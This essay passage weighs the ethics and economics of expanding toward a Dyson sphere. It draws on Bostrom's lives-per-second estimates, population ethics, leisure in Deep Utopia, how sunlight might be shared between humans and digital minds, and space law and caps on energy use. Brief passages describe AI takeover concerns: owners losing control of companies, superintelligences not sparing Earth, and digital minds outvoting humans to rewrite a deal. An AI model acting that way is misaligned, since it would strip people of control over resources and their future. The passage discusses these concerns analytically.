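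Pueyo's remedy is degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller economy with more sharing and less competition. Pueyo hopes the rich will support it, since they would otherwise lose their place along with everyone else. But the thought experiment assumes that governments hardly restrain markets and, like Critch's story of the production web, that owners lose control of their companies. The argument is a good reason to keep people in charge of companies, but a weaker reason to shrink the economy.

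### The case for expansion

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how many people could live on starlight that now goes unused. The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. He took an estimate that computers around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and assumed that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could exist at once is then

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

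If each simulated person lives for a century, every second of delay loses roughly 10²⁹ lives. For readers who doubt that simulated people count, Bostrom also gave a cautious estimate that assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star, which puts the loss at more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom estimates that computers powered by our Sun could run 10²⁵ minds, but his cautious figure of 10 billion people is only slightly more than the number alive today. Much of this case for a Dyson sphere therefore depends on digital minds having experiences, and nobody knows whether they would, although space habitats could hold far more than 10 billion people.

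Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the calculation seems to favour growing as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose only about 1 percent of a billion-year future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay at least that long. By the same reasoning, spreading the 44 doublings over 440 years instead of 44 would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than one in 2.5 million. Someone who accepts this argument should want expansion eventually but has very little reason to hurry.

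Many people reject the argument at an earlier step, because they see no duty to create people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, nobody is worse off if the 10²⁵ minds never exist.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a strict version of Narveson's slogan would leave us with no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Climate policy changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born, and on the strict version we owe nothing to people whose existence depends on our choices. Most people find it hard to accept that we have no such reason. A milder version, which gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, avoids the problem but brings back some reason to create happy lives.

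Bostrom considered what would follow if only existing people mattered. If some of them could live long enough to use the resources of other stars, speed would become more important, because anyone who died of old age before then would not benefit. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance of such long lives below about 1 percent.

### Why machines building machines would not count

None of these arguments depends on growth being valuable in itself. Bostrom counted lives worth living, so by his measure an economy that used all the Sun's light to make steel and robots would be a total loss if neither the robots nor anyone else felt anything.

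In the terms of the growth calculations, running minds for their own sake is consumption and building collectors is investment. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might invest nearly everything for a time, like the planner in the turnpike theorem, but would eventually have to switch to consumption. An economy that never switched would use up the resources without producing any of the lives that justified taking them.

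The lives also have to be good. Bostrom later estimated that the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ human lives, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his 2014 book. In a passage quoted in *How big is the cosmic endowment?*, he compared the happiness in each life to a single teardrop of joy and urged readers to make sure "these truly are tears of joy".

Mistakes would do enormous harm at that scale. If one life in a hundred were miserable, and a miserable life counted a little over a hundred times as heavily as a happy one, the expansion would do more harm than good. Some philosophers go further, holding that we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives but none to create happy ones. For them, even a small risk of misery is an argument against expanding.

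### What people would do with unlimited leisure

If people kept only a small part of this wealth, they would still have to find something to do. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which human effort has no practical use. Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. One is "shallow redundancy", in which machines have taken people's jobs. Bostrom considers this problem fairly superficial. His answer is a culture that teaches people to enjoy hobbies, nature, games, food and conversation, and he finds historical precedents for it.

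With "deep redundancy", even hobbies would lose their practical point. Nanobots could keep people fit while they slept, and AI could edit new skills into their brains, so nobody would need to exercise or study. Bostrom suggests that AI could give people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes another of his ideas, the "gift of purpose", in which a friend asks for something that only you can give, because the friend wants it from you personally.

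Some philosophers think a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people couldn't do if machines did everything better. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but notes that Bostrom never works out how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure and beauty. O'Neill and colleagues are more worried about a "meaning vacuum" and would guarantee people socially useful jobs, such as restoring damaged landscapes.

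A culture of games, gardens and conversation would need very little of the Sun's output. Bostrom also imagines greatly enhanced minds, which could need much more, so his book doesn't settle how large an economy people with unlimited leisure would want.

### How much each side would have to give up

The Earth intercepts a tiny part of the Sun's light. If R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the share is

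πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in two billion. An economy that doubled every year would make up for losing that share in about a fiftieth of a second.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a far more generous division, with 0.01 percent of resources for humans and the rest for digital minds. If humans received 0.01 percent of the Sun's output, each of eight billion people would have nearly 5 terawatts, about a quarter of what all humanity uses now. Shulman and Bostrom guess that most people would find this division at least 90 percent as good as humans having everything.

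The table is a check on that guess, calculated with the formula for the benefit people get from consumption. Assuming consumption rises in step with energy use, it shows how much of the benefit of growing from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output people would get by growing to only part of that output.

| What people keep | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 1.35 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
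| Ten times today's energy use | 8% | 55% | 90% |
| Energy equal to all the Earth's sunlight | 30% | 96% | 99.99% |
| 0.01 percent of the Sun's output | 70% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The guess holds at the average elasticity that economists gave in the survey Binder cites. It fails if every doubling is worth as much as the last, as the American happiness data suggest. People who want a quiet life with pleasant surroundings would lose nothing, because they wouldn't use the extra energy.

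Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way as a "small preserve" for humans and giving every other galaxy to blissful machines. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, raises a problem for utilitarians who want as many happy minds as possible. On Bostrom's figures, giving up even 0.01 percent means 10²¹ fewer minds. The other galaxies would be the same either way, so the preserve might simply mean 10²⁴ happy beings in the Milky Way instead of a possible 10⁴⁵. Haggstrom doubts that anyone who gives great weight to morality could choose that, but admits to preferring the preserve too.

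The utilitarian's best reason to compromise is the risk of getting nothing. A 50 percent chance of winning everything is worth half the total on average, while the deal guarantees 99.99 percent of it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that compromise is usually better than fighting for total control, unless the two sides want exactly opposite things.

Dividing the Sun's power takes more than leaving the Earth its share of sunlight, because solar panels around the Sun would give off waste heat in all directions and warm the Earth even if they never blocked its light. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels only if the panels were beyond the Earth's orbit. A partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun could collect 4 percent of the Sun's power while warming the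 Earth by less than 3°C. It would cover 22 percent of the sky at that distance, according to pv magazine, and take silicon equal to about 40 percent of Mercury's mass.

An economy that stopped there would still have completed more than 39 of the 44 doublings. To go further, the builders would have to control the Earth's temperature, because leaving a gap in the sphere would not be enough to prevent overheating.

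Builders who spared the Earth would also give up a larger share of the available rock than of the Sun's light. The Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so builders who ran short of rock might want to use it.

### Disagreements that a division would not settle

Some people value space for its own sake. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes that people use at most one eighth of the solar system's usable materials for as long as growth stays exponential. An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's known iron ore reserves, so at 3.5 percent growth a year, the space economy would not reach the limit for 400 years. After that, three more doublings would use up the rest in 60 years.

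Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth as the limit mainly to leave enough time to stop. If use doubled every year, that limit would give only three years' warning. To get 60 years' warning at that speed, people would have to stop 60 doublings before the materials ran out. Elvis and Milligan's forecast of material use contains only 23 doublings, 20 in the first 400 years and three in the last 60. They also argue that people should agree on a limit early, before anyone has much to lose from it, and very fast growth makes that advice more urgent.

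This proposal conflicts with Bostrom's argument much more seriously than keeping the Earth does. Someone who values every extra happy mind equally would lose up to seven-eighths of what the materials could support. The proposal excludes the Sun, but some people want to use it too. *On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, predicts that advanced AI will take the Sun apart for its matter within 10,000 years. One reader replied that most people would vote against this in any reasonably democratic system. Another suggested that lamps using less than a billionth of the Sun's output could imitate sunlight for people who stayed on Earth, but that wouldn't satisfy anyone who cares about the real Sun.

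Even people who want to preserve the Earth may disagree about what to preserve. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review of Bostrom's book, quotes a footnote in which Bostrom attacks the idea of preserving nature exactly as it is, including its predators. People who want to leave a forest wild would be in conflict with people who want to redesign it.

Giving each group its own region works best when the groups want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explains that two sides have much less to gain from trade when both always want more resources and disagree about how to use them. Threats are also a problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his share.

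The people on Earth would also depend on neighbours with billions of times their power. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares asking for the Earth's share of sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He could easily afford it, but he won't send it to you. A small request is easier to grant for someone who already cares about people, but its size doesn't make anyone care.

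Shulman and Bostrom think such a deal would be harder to keep than to design. A million digital minds that doubled in number every month would outnumber humanity after 13 months. If they could vote, they could change the deal, and if they all received a basic income, the money for it would soon run out. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying. They think people would likewise limit their own reproduction if they could have a baby every few minutes. They also suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the deal, though they acknowledge that designing someone to consent may be wrong.

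### Laws and taxes that could set the division

Public ownership would give everyone a claim on the machines. O'Neill and colleagues suggest nationalising AI development or running it through an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Alaska and Norway already invest public wealth through funds. Alaska's pays residents a yearly dividend, and Norway's is worth roughly $2 trillion.

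But owning the machines would not by itself let citizens decide how fast the machines multiply. Norway's guideline is to spend about 3 percent of its fund a year. A fund that followed the same rule while earning 59 percent would grow by 56 percent. Citizens who wanted slower growth would have to make the fund pay out a large share of its profits, and they would need a government that still listened to them.

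An ordinary wealth tax would hardly slow the expansion either. At a return of 59 percent, a 2 percent tax would lengthen the doubling time by about two weeks, and only if the government spent the revenue on consumption. The Skidelskys favoured a progressive tax on spending, to discourage people from competing through what they buy. In an automated economy, that tax could have the opposite effect, because owners could avoid it by building more machines.

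Taxes on resource use make expansion more expensive but don't limit its size. If a tax halved the demand for energy in an economy that doubled every year, energy use would be back at its old level a year later. O'Neill and colleagues also propose caps, which limit the quantity directly, including limits on the energy data centres use and "compute budgets" for AI. For example, countries could limit energy use on Earth to ten times today's level. That would be enough for everyone to live like a wealthy American, and the waste heat would cause only about 0.1°C of warming. Anyone who wanted to use more energy would have to build in space.

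Such a cap would protect the Earth without requiring agreement about the rest of the solar system. It would be hard to enforce, because every country with factories would have to accept inspections and no later government could be allowed to raise the limit. Whether countries could keep to the cap while competing with rivals would depend on how quickly they could detect cheating.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main existing law on space, bans countries from claiming the Moon, planets or any other part of space as territory. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do there, so a government could refuse to license a project. The treaty leaves unclear who owns material that a company mines. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

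The treaty also doesn't divide up sunlight. A company could fill the best orbits with collectors, leaving no room for latecomers, without claiming to own the orbits. The treaty has no court or police force of its own, and any country can leave with one year's notice, during which a fast-growing economy could double in size.
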